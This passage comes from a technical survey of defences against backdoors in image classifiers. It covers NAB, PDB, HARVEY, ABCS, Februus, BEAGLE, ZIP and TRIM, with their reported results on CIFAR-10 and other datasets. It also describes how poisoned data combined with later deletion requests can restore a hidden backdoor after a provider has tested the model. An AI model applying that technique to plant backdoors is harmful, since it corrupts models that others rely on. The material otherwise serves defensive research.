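1. Pick out a small set of suspicious training images, by default 5% of the data. One way is to look for images that the network learns unusually fast.
2. Guess the true label of each suspect, for example with a second network trained on a small verified set.
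3. Where the guess differs from the given label, put a 2×2 black square in the top left corner of the image and give it the guessed label.
4. Train normally, and put the black square on every later input.

The network learns to assign the target label to images with the attacker's trigger unless they also contain the black square. The defender stamps the square after the attacker has altered the input, so the attacker can't cover it. Stamping the square twice has the same effect as stamping it once, so adding it to an input in advance achieves nothing.

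On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, NAB cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 0.93% and the blend's from 100% to 0.29%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. NAB also worked when each class had its own target, leaving success rates of 2.66% for the patch and 1.48% for the blend.

Although the success rate was low, the network classified only about 72% of marked pictures correctly with either trigger, because many of the guessed labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest running each input with and without the black square and rejecting it if the two predictions differ. This rejected 98.6% of the pictures with the patch and 97.2% of those with the blend, along with 2.8% and 1.5% of clean pictures. The network would have misclassified many of the rejected clean pictures anyway.

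NAB fails if the defender treats too few images. Against an attack that gives each picture a different trigger and poisons 20% of the data, treating 1% of the images as suspects left the attack's success rate at 82.17%, while treating 5% left it at 0.64%. Liu and colleagues also point out that the black square only suppresses the attacker's backdoor, which stays in the network and works again if the network is run without the square.

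*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) presents PDB, a method that doesn't search for suspect images. It needs a set of clean images 10% the size of the training data. The defender stamps these with a patch whose pixels have the value 2, on a scale where white is 1. No image file can contain that value, so an attacker can't copy the patch into the training data, and no ordinary picture contains it by accident.

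PDB also shifts the label of each stamped image to the next class, so a stamped ship (class 8 in CIFAR-10) is labeled a truck (class 9). The network trains on these images together with the possibly poisoned dataset. After training, the defender stamps every input and moves the predicted label back by one. To make the defender's patch dominate, PDB includes each stamped image five times per pass through the data and adds noisy copies.

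With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, PDB reduced the patch's success rate from 88.74% to 0.38% and the blend's from 99.61% to 0.70%. It reduced the success rate of BppAttack, the colour-rounding trigger, from 99.34% to 1.90%. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.6 points with the patch and 2.3 with the blend. Training took about twice as long as without a defence.

The shifted labels make these success rates hard to interpret. The attacker's target was class 0, aeroplanes. If the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's patch, the network outputs 0 for a marked image of a ship, and moving the label back by one gives class 9, trucks. This prediction is wrong, but it doesn't count as a successful attack if the rate is measured after the label is moved back. The success rate could therefore be near zero even when the trigger overrides the patch.

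Wei and colleagues have other evidence that the patch dominates. In a network with the BadNets backdoor, adding the patch greatly reduced the changes that the attacker's trigger caused in the neurons. The success rate also stayed below 1% under stronger attacks, with patches of up to 10×10 pixels and poisoning rates of up to 30%. Measuring accuracy on marked pictures would be a better test, as would using an attack that allows for the shift in labels.

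Their comparison with NAB shows how much that method depends on its first two steps, finding suspect images and guessing their labels. If either step fails, both the patch and the blend still work, whether or not the trigger is idempotent. On CIFAR-10, NAB again stopped both, but BppAttack still succeeded 76.94% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, with a large transformer network, the patch and the blend each succeeded 99.8% of the time despite NAB, and clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 29% and 38%, respectively. Liu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 1.09% for the blend on the same dataset with a different network.

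### Several triggers in one dataset

Stamping a known patch on every image cancels only that patch. If the defender knows several patches, they can stamp all of them in a fixed order. By the covering rule, adding any of them beforehand then makes no difference. Each extra patch hides more of the picture, and any blended trigger survives for the reasons given above.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, tested whether many triggers can work side by side. They put ten in CIFAR-10, each on its own set of images, and averaged the success rates over four network architectures. The table shows the patch and the blend, first with one target for all ten triggers and then with each image's next class as its target:

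| Images per trigger | Patch, one target | Blend, one target | Patch, next class | Blend, next class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100.00% | 99.61% | 93.75% | 82.80% |
| 50 | 100.00% | 95.59% | 65.50% | 29.65% |
| 25 | 96.38% | 82.09% | 28.25% | 16.85% |
| 10 | 42.83% | 52.38% | 1.05% | 8.70% |

When each trigger has 500 images, the triggers barely interfere with one another. The patch does better than the blend until the number falls to ten images each, where the blend does better. *TARE* also reports a higher success rate for the blend at ten images, but its rates for both triggers are much lower. The other nine triggers may explain the difference, since several resemble the patch and all have the same target. Two of the four networks were also transformers pretrained on other data.

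In another experiment, Li, He and colleagues trained one network on the triggers in turn. A backdoor that responded to a single changed pixel worked 91.85% of the time at first, 40.95% after the network had learned the BadNets patch, and 2.48% after a third trigger. They call this overwriting, but it happens in the network's weights. No image carries two triggers, so no trigger covers another. The effect can also reverse, as when the success rate of the BadNets patch fell to 45% and then returned to 100% once the network learned a similar trigger.

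They also blended four triggers into the same picture, one after another, each at an opacity of 0.25. Later blends fade earlier ones, so the last trigger has about 2.4 times the weight of the first (1/0.75³). The order had little effect on the success rate, which reached at least 90%. At the end of training, two of the four triggers, each used alone, worked 52.86% and 21.37% of the time.

### Dropping the poisoned images

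A defender who can find the poisoned images can remove them instead of stamping the whole dataset. This gets rid of the wrong labels as well as the triggers and leaves the clean images intact. It works whether or not the trigger is idempotent, provided the poisoned images stand out from the clean ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, find the poisoned images by training a network to be as backdoored as possible. Their method, HARVEY, starts with an ordinary network and selects the half of the images that it fits best, which includes most of the poisoned ones. HARVEY then trains a new network to fit that half and misclassify the rest, and repeats the selection with the new network. After about ten rounds, the network has learned little besides the backdoor.

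HARVEY measures fit with the loss C(1 − q), where q is the probability the network gives the image's label and C is a constant. It flags an image when the loss is below C/2, meaning q is above one half. By the last round, most clean images of the target class are also flagged, so HARVEY uses the network from the first round to recover them.

On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned images, HARVEY found all the poisoned images for both the patch and the blend. It also removed about 4,000 clean images with the patch and 2,200 with the blend. When models were trained on the remaining images, the attack success rates were 0.56% for the patch and 0.58% for the blend.

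*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, a 2026 paper by the same two researchers, presents ABCS, a method that keeps only the images whose predictions stay uncertain longest, rather than trying to find every clean image. Predictions for poisoned images become confident early in training because the trigger indicates the label. ABCS measures the entropy of each prediction after every pass through the data, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and averages them over 40 passes because values from a single pass are too erratic to rely on.

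To widen the gap, ABCS adds a training step that makes the network less confident about images that are already difficult for it. With ten classes, the target probability is 19% for the image's own label and 9% for each of the others. ABCS then keeps the roughly 55% of images with the most uncertain predictions and trains a new network on them. That set contained no images poisoned with the patch or the ordinary blend, and the new network was about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset.

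The four defences compare as follows on CIFAR-10. The change in clean accuracy is in percentage points, with the patch first and the blend second:

| Defence | Poisoning rate | Clean data needed | Patch, success rate after | Blend, success rate after | Change in clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAB | 10% | 5%, to guess labels | 0.93% | 0.29% | −0.7, −0.9 |
| PDB | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.70% | −1.6, −2.3 |
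| HARVEY | 10% | None | 0.56% | 0.58% | −0.5, −0.6 |
| ABCS | 5% | None | 1.00% | 0.77% | −0.2, +0.1 |

The networks and training settings differ, so the small gaps between rows mean little. Within each row, the patch and the blend are less than one percentage point apart. These methods don't depend on how the trigger combines with the image, whereas stamping with the attacker's own trigger would affect the patch and the blend very differently.

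Older methods of this kind did worse on the blend than on the patch. In the tests of ABCS, a defence called ABL left an attack success rate of 0.36% for the patch and 34.98% for the blend, and another called CBD left 20.15% and 47.21%. The blend results had standard deviations of 38 and 28 points between runs, respectively. A blend can therefore be harder to filter out of a dataset, though it wasn't for the newer methods.

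They work less well against Adaptive Blend, a version designed to make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. Its success rate was 75.42% after HARVEY and 5.71% after ABCS. About 150 of the 28,000 images that ABCS kept, or 0.5%, were poisoned.

### How data deletion can bring a backdoor back

In the example with half of the images stamped, 24,750 correctly labelled images with the patch outweighed the 500 poisoned ones. If someone removed those 24,750 images and the owner retrained the network, every remaining image with the patch would have the target label, and the backdoor would return.

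Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data, and regulators' guidance suggests that this may extend to models trained on it. The surest way to remove the data's influence from a model is to retrain it without the deleted examples. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit deletion requests by contributing two sets of images, one that does the harm and one that hides it, and later asking for the second set to be deleted.

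Their attack makes the network misclassify one particular picture without a trigger, and their paper does not cover backdoors. But they give a simple example of why hiding works. Suppose there are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the penalty for an image is −y f(x), where y is its label and f(x) is the network's output. A copy of the image with the opposite label has the penalty +y f(x). The two penalties add up to zero whatever the network's weights are, so training proceeds as if neither image were there. Deleting one image restores the other's full effect. Ordinary training uses other penalties, so the cancellation in real networks is only approximate.

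Later work applies the idea to backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), images that hide the backdoor keep the attack success rate low while the provider tests the new model. After release, requests to delete those images restore the backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a version where every contributed image keeps its correct label, because wrong labels are easier to notice when someone inspects the data or checks a deletion request.

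The provider would therefore have to repeat its backdoor test after a deletion, because the test it ran before release doesn't cover the new model. Even perfect deletion doesn't help, since it gives exactly the model that would have resulted from training on the poisoned images without the images that hid them. Random deletions are much less of a concern. If 10% of all users withdraw their images, about 10% of the poisoned images go too, and the balance stays roughly the same. It shifts only when the requests fall mainly on the correctly labelled images with the trigger, so a provider might look for a shared pattern among the images it has been asked to delete.

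## BEAGLE and Februus: restoring the picture under a trigger

Some systems can't reject a suspicious picture. A self-driving car, for example, still has to read a stop sign with a sticker on it. The defender of such a system can try to restore the picture and give the result to the same backdoored network.

The defender has to guess the pixels under an opaque patch, but can compute the pixels under a blended trigger if its pattern and opacity are known. In practice, the defender has only estimates of both.

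### When the pattern and opacity are estimates

The results in this subsection follow from the blend formula, except where a study is named. Write α′ and p′ for the defender's estimates of the opacity α and the pattern p. The recovered pixel is x′ = (T(x) − α′p′)/(1 − α′), and substituting T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp gives its error:

x′ − x = [(α′ − α)(x − p) − α′(p′ − p)] / (1 − α′).

The first term comes from the wrong opacity and the second from the wrong pattern. Both are divided by 1 − α′, so the same mistake does more damage under a stronger blend. The table shows this for a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of 250, on the scale from 0 to 255:

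| True opacity | Marked pixel | Recovered, pattern taken as 230 | Recovered, opacity taken as 0.05 too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 130 | 105 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 120 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 235 | 280 | −50 |

In the last row, both results are outside the permitted range. When α = 1, meaning the patch is opaque, the formula divides zero by zero.

If the defender has the right pattern but estimates its opacity as α′ instead of α, the recovered picture is still a blend, with the pattern at opacity (α − α′)/(1 − α′). For example, estimating 0.1 when the true opacity is 0.2 leaves the pattern at about 0.11. Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on the cartoon at 0.2 responded to it at 0.1 only about 21% of the time, so even this poor estimate would stop most attacks. An estimate that is too high leaves a faint negative of the pattern.

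### Februus: cutting out a region and filling it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) restores each picture just before the network classifies it. It uses Grad-CAM, a standard way of mapping which parts of a picture contributed most to the predicted label, to find the most influential area, then replaces that area with a grey box. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, fills the box. The GAN trains on unlabelled pictures with randomly placed holes, while two other networks check whether the whole picture and the filled area look real.

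Februus doesn't first decide whether a picture carries a trigger, so it also cuts into clean ones. To limit the damage, the defender chooses the largest area that costs less than two percentage points of accuracy on a set of test pictures. Doan and colleagues tested the method on networks with a flower, a Post-it note, a flag or a facial tattoo as the trigger. Each attack had worked on 100% of pictures:

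| Pictures | ASR after | Accuracy on restored marked pictures | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The flower on CIFAR-10 covered 8×8 pixels, or 6% of the picture, and the network recognised the restored pictures almost as well as clean ones. On both sets of traffic signs, the network recognised marked pictures better than clean ones after both had gone through Februus, probably because Grad-CAM points to the sticker on a marked sign but to part of the sign itself on a clean one.

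Filling works less well as the patch grows. On German traffic signs, accuracy began to fall once the Post-it note covered more than 14% of the picture. At 25%, accuracy was 80.61%, although the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time. Februus also had trouble with a trigger that worked only on pictures of certain people. The attack success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the restored pictures was 83.61%.

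A pattern blended over the whole picture has no single region to cut out, so Februus would have to replace the entire picture to remove all of it. Outside the box that Februus replaces, the pattern stays at the opacity it was blended at. The original pixels are still present under the pattern, but Februus discards them inside the box and leaves them mixed with the trigger everywhere else.

### BEAGLE: separating the picture from the trigger

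BEAGLE, whose scanners did well on warps and filters, is meant to investigate an attack after someone has noticed it. Cheng and colleagues give it the backdoored network, ten pictures containing the trigger with their original and target labels, about 100 clean pictures, and a GAN trained on similar images. BEAGLE then tries to recover both the original pictures and the trigger.

The blend formula alone can't separate them. Suppose the marked pixel is 130 and the opacity is known to be 0.2. An original of 100 with a pattern of 250 gives 130, but so does an original of 110 with a pattern of 210. More marked pictures don't settle it, because each adds one known value and one unknown original at every pixel. BEAGLE therefore also relies on what real pictures look like and on how the network responds. It repeats these steps:

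1. Start with a rough trigger and remove it from the marked pictures with the inverse formula. Adjust the brightness and contrast of the results to match the clean pictures, since early results tend to be dark and noisy.
2. Use the GAN to find a realistic picture close to each result.
3. Remove these realistic pictures from the marked ones, which gives a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Stamp that trigger on the restored pictures and compare the results with the marked pictures that the investigator supplied.
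5. Stamp it on the clean pictures too, and check that the network gives all the stamped pictures the target label.
6. Check that the network gives the restored pictures their original labels.

BEAGLE adjusts the pictures and the trigger together to reduce the errors in all these comparisons.

One of BEAGLE's two formulas for the trigger is the mask formula that Neural Cleanse uses, (1 − m)x + mp, which covers both patches and blends. For a patch, the mask is close to 0 or 1 everywhere, and for a blend it is roughly constant. Solving the formula for the clean image x requires dividing by 1 − m, which is impossible where the mask reaches 1, so the restored pixels under a patch have to come from the GAN.

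The second formula is for transformations such as filters and warps. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The weights can vary across the image, but BEAGLE penalises abrupt changes in the weights between nearby pixels. A colour filter needs only the weight on the pixel itself, while a half-pixel shift gives a weight of 0.5 to the pixel itself and 0.5 to the one next to it. The six-pixel shift in *BATT* wouldn't fit, because it copies from a pixel outside the neighbourhood. These transformations have no simple inverse, so BEAGLE again relies on the GAN to remove them.

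BEAGLE briefly tries each formula and keeps the one whose trigger works best on the clean pictures. For BadNets, a mask of zeros and ones gave a trigger that worked 99% of the time, against 87% for a constant mask. For an attack that blends in a second picture like a reflection in a window, the constant mask did better, at 96% against 76%. A mask of zeros and ones makes an idempotent trigger, so for these two attacks BEAGLE in effect determined from ten marked pictures whether the trigger was idempotent. But a trigger with the wrong kind of mask still worked most of the time, so a working reconstruction doesn't prove that the mask is right.

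### Results for patches and blends

Cheng and colleagues used ten attacks and 2,532 models in all, mostly to test the scanners. Their comparison with Februus is much smaller, covering 30 combinations of attack, dataset and network, with ten marked pictures to restore in each. On average, the networks correctly classified 100% of the pictures that BEAGLE restored and 38% of those that Februus restored. When the researchers stamped the recovered triggers on new pictures, BEAGLE's triggers worked 96% of the time and Februus's 45%.

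The averages for Februus hide a large difference between patches and blends. In the next table, the blend is a fixed noise pattern, and the last three columns give the average difference from the true original, where lower is better:

| Trigger | Februus, correctly classified | Difference, marked picture | Difference, Februus | Difference, BEAGLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
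| Patch, faces | 10 of 10 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 2 of 10 | 0.183 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| Blend, faces | 0 of 10 | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.254 |

When the trigger is a patch, the pictures restored by Februus are further from the originals than the pictures with the trigger were, yet the network classifies most of the restored pictures correctly. Removing the trigger may be enough for a classifier even if the filled region is inaccurate, but it isn't enough for a person who needs to know what was under the patch.

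BEAGLE's 100% is less impressive than it looks, because correct labels are one of the things it optimises for. Unlike Februus, it is given the original label of each marked picture, and it adjusts the restored picture until the network outputs that label. For the blend on CIFAR-10, its restored pictures are slightly further from the originals than the marked ones were, but the network still labels all ten correctly.

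The tests with fewer marked pictures show the same thing. With only two pictures from the reflection attack, the average difference between the restored pictures and the originals rose from 0.217 to 0.459, about the same as for the marked pictures themselves, while accuracy stayed at 100%. So a blend leaves the original in the picture, but BEAGLE doesn't recover it accurately when it also has to estimate the trigger.

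The 96% for triggers is stronger evidence because it comes from pictures that BEAGLE didn't use in its search. The triggers BEAGLE recovered for the patch and the blend both worked 100% of the time on every dataset where Cheng and colleagues tested them. The piece Februus cut out of a blended picture worked 16% to 44% of the time.

The triggers that BEAGLE recovers can also be used for unlearning. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues retrained networks on 1% of the original training data, adding the recovered trigger to correctly labelled images. The patch's success rate fell from 100% to 1.3% and the blend's to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points respectively. Retraining without the trigger left success rates of 17.4% for the patch and 0.5% for the blend, so recovering the trigger helped only against the patch.

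### Blurring, noise and diffusion models

Februus and BEAGLE both need access to the inside of the network. Someone who uses a classifier through an online service sees only its predictions, and newer methods restore pictures without any further access to the classifier. Several of them use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time.

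The simplest approach adds noise to the suspicious picture and has a diffusion model remove the noise, hopefully along with the trigger. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested this on 500 pictures per setting and found that it left attack success rates high and reduced clean accuracy. The diffusion model changed fine details, which matters especially for recognising faces.

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called ZIP, which first blurs the picture, for example by averaging small blocks of pixels. A diffusion model then generates a sharp picture consistent with the blurred one. The blurred picture still contains a blurred trigger, which should be subtracted, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is. Shi and colleagues omit the subtraction because they expect the blurred trigger to be small, and they use a better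 approximation in the later steps of generation.

The size of the term depends on the trigger. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ZIP averages blocks of 4×4 pixels. A 3×3 white patch inside a black block gives an average of 9/16, or 0.56, so the generated picture should have something bright there, though not necessarily a square. With a fine chessboard blended in at 0.2, every block contains equal amounts of black and white, and only a slight loss of contrast remains. A cartoon with large light and dark areas, blended in at the same strength, survives the averaging, since a background of 0.4 becomes 0.52 under a white area and 0.32 under a black one. How much of the trigger remains after the blur therefore depends on how coarse the pattern is, not on whether the trigger is idempotent.

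*BadToken* (2025) reports a similar problem with an image-captioning model. ZIP's diffusion model largely restored the trigger, especially when it was a patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier restoration methods for working only on small triggers in the corners of pictures. Their method, *SampDetox*, also uses noise and a diffusion model, and they note that more noise destroys more of the trigger but also more of the picture. *SampDetox* includes a step that locates the trigger, which would let a defender treat that area differently from the rest.

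The trade-off doesn't clearly favour patches or blends. At any single pixel, it takes much less noise to hide a faint blend than an opaque patch. But the blend changes every pixel, and a network that combines information across pixels can detect a pattern that is invisible at any one of them.

According to *Lite-BD* (2026), existing restoration methods still work only on local triggers and depend strongly on the dataset.

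### TRIM: repainting only the suspicious regions

TRIM, the method from *Beyond Small Patches*, resembles Februus but finds the trigger by trial and error, using only the network's predictions instead of Grad-CAM. It divides the picture into regions with a general-purpose program called Segment Anything and skips those that cover more than 25% of the picture, because they are probably the main object or the background. It fills regions from neighbouring pixels in small pictures and with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion in large ones.

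Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ZIP on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. "None" means no defence:

| Data and trigger | Clean accuracy: none | ZIP | TRIM | ASR: none | ZIP | TRIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.3% | 78.8% | 87.2% | 97.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 91.0% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
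| ImageNet-10, patch | 85.1% | 67.7% | 78.7% | 96.0% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-10, blend | 83.3% | 63.2% | 77.1% | 100.0% | 88.1% | 6.1% |

ZIP lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 20 percentage points and TRIM by 3 to 6. ZIP stops the blend on CIFAR-10 but hardly affects it on ImageNet-10, possibly because the same blur removes less of a pattern that has been enlarged with the picture. Patch size also matters for ZIP. With a 7×7 patch on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 39.1% of the time after ZIP, but only 0.55% after TRIM. But in that test, clean accuracy was 82.3% without a defence and 87.2% with TRIM. Repainting clean pictures is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so these two accuracies may not be comparable.

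TRIM's success against the blend is surprising, because repainting a few small regions shouldn't remove a pattern that covers the whole picture. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't describe their blended pattern, and they say the triggers in this comparison are 3×3 pixels. If that includes the blend, then the blend is a faint patch that TRIM can repaint like any other. On these two datasets and four others, the blend's success rate after TRIM was always higher than the patch's, by 0.1 to 8.6 percentage points.

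TRIM repaints a region if doing so changes the predicted label, which makes a low attack success rate fairly easy to reach. On a marked picture, the network then no longer gives the target label, but the new label could still be wrong. The paper also measures how often the correct label returns for BadNets and three other attacks, but not for the blend.

The same rule explains much of the accuracy lost on clean pictures. If TRIM finds one region of a clean picture where repainting changes the label, it keeps that change, which usually makes a correct prediction wrong. In tests of four other attacks, TRIM had false-alarm rates of 5.2%, 2.9%, 5.1% and 6.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 5.6, 1.9, 4.5 and 5.4 points.

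Two triggers for the same label can make the search fail, because if either one is removed, the other still produces that label. TRIM can also be slow, since repainting takes about seven seconds for each large picture. However, it stores the regions it has already checked, and after 1,000 pictures it had to test only 28% of new ones. Februus took at most 30 milliseconds per picture, but it needs access to the network's internals and a GAN trained on similar images.
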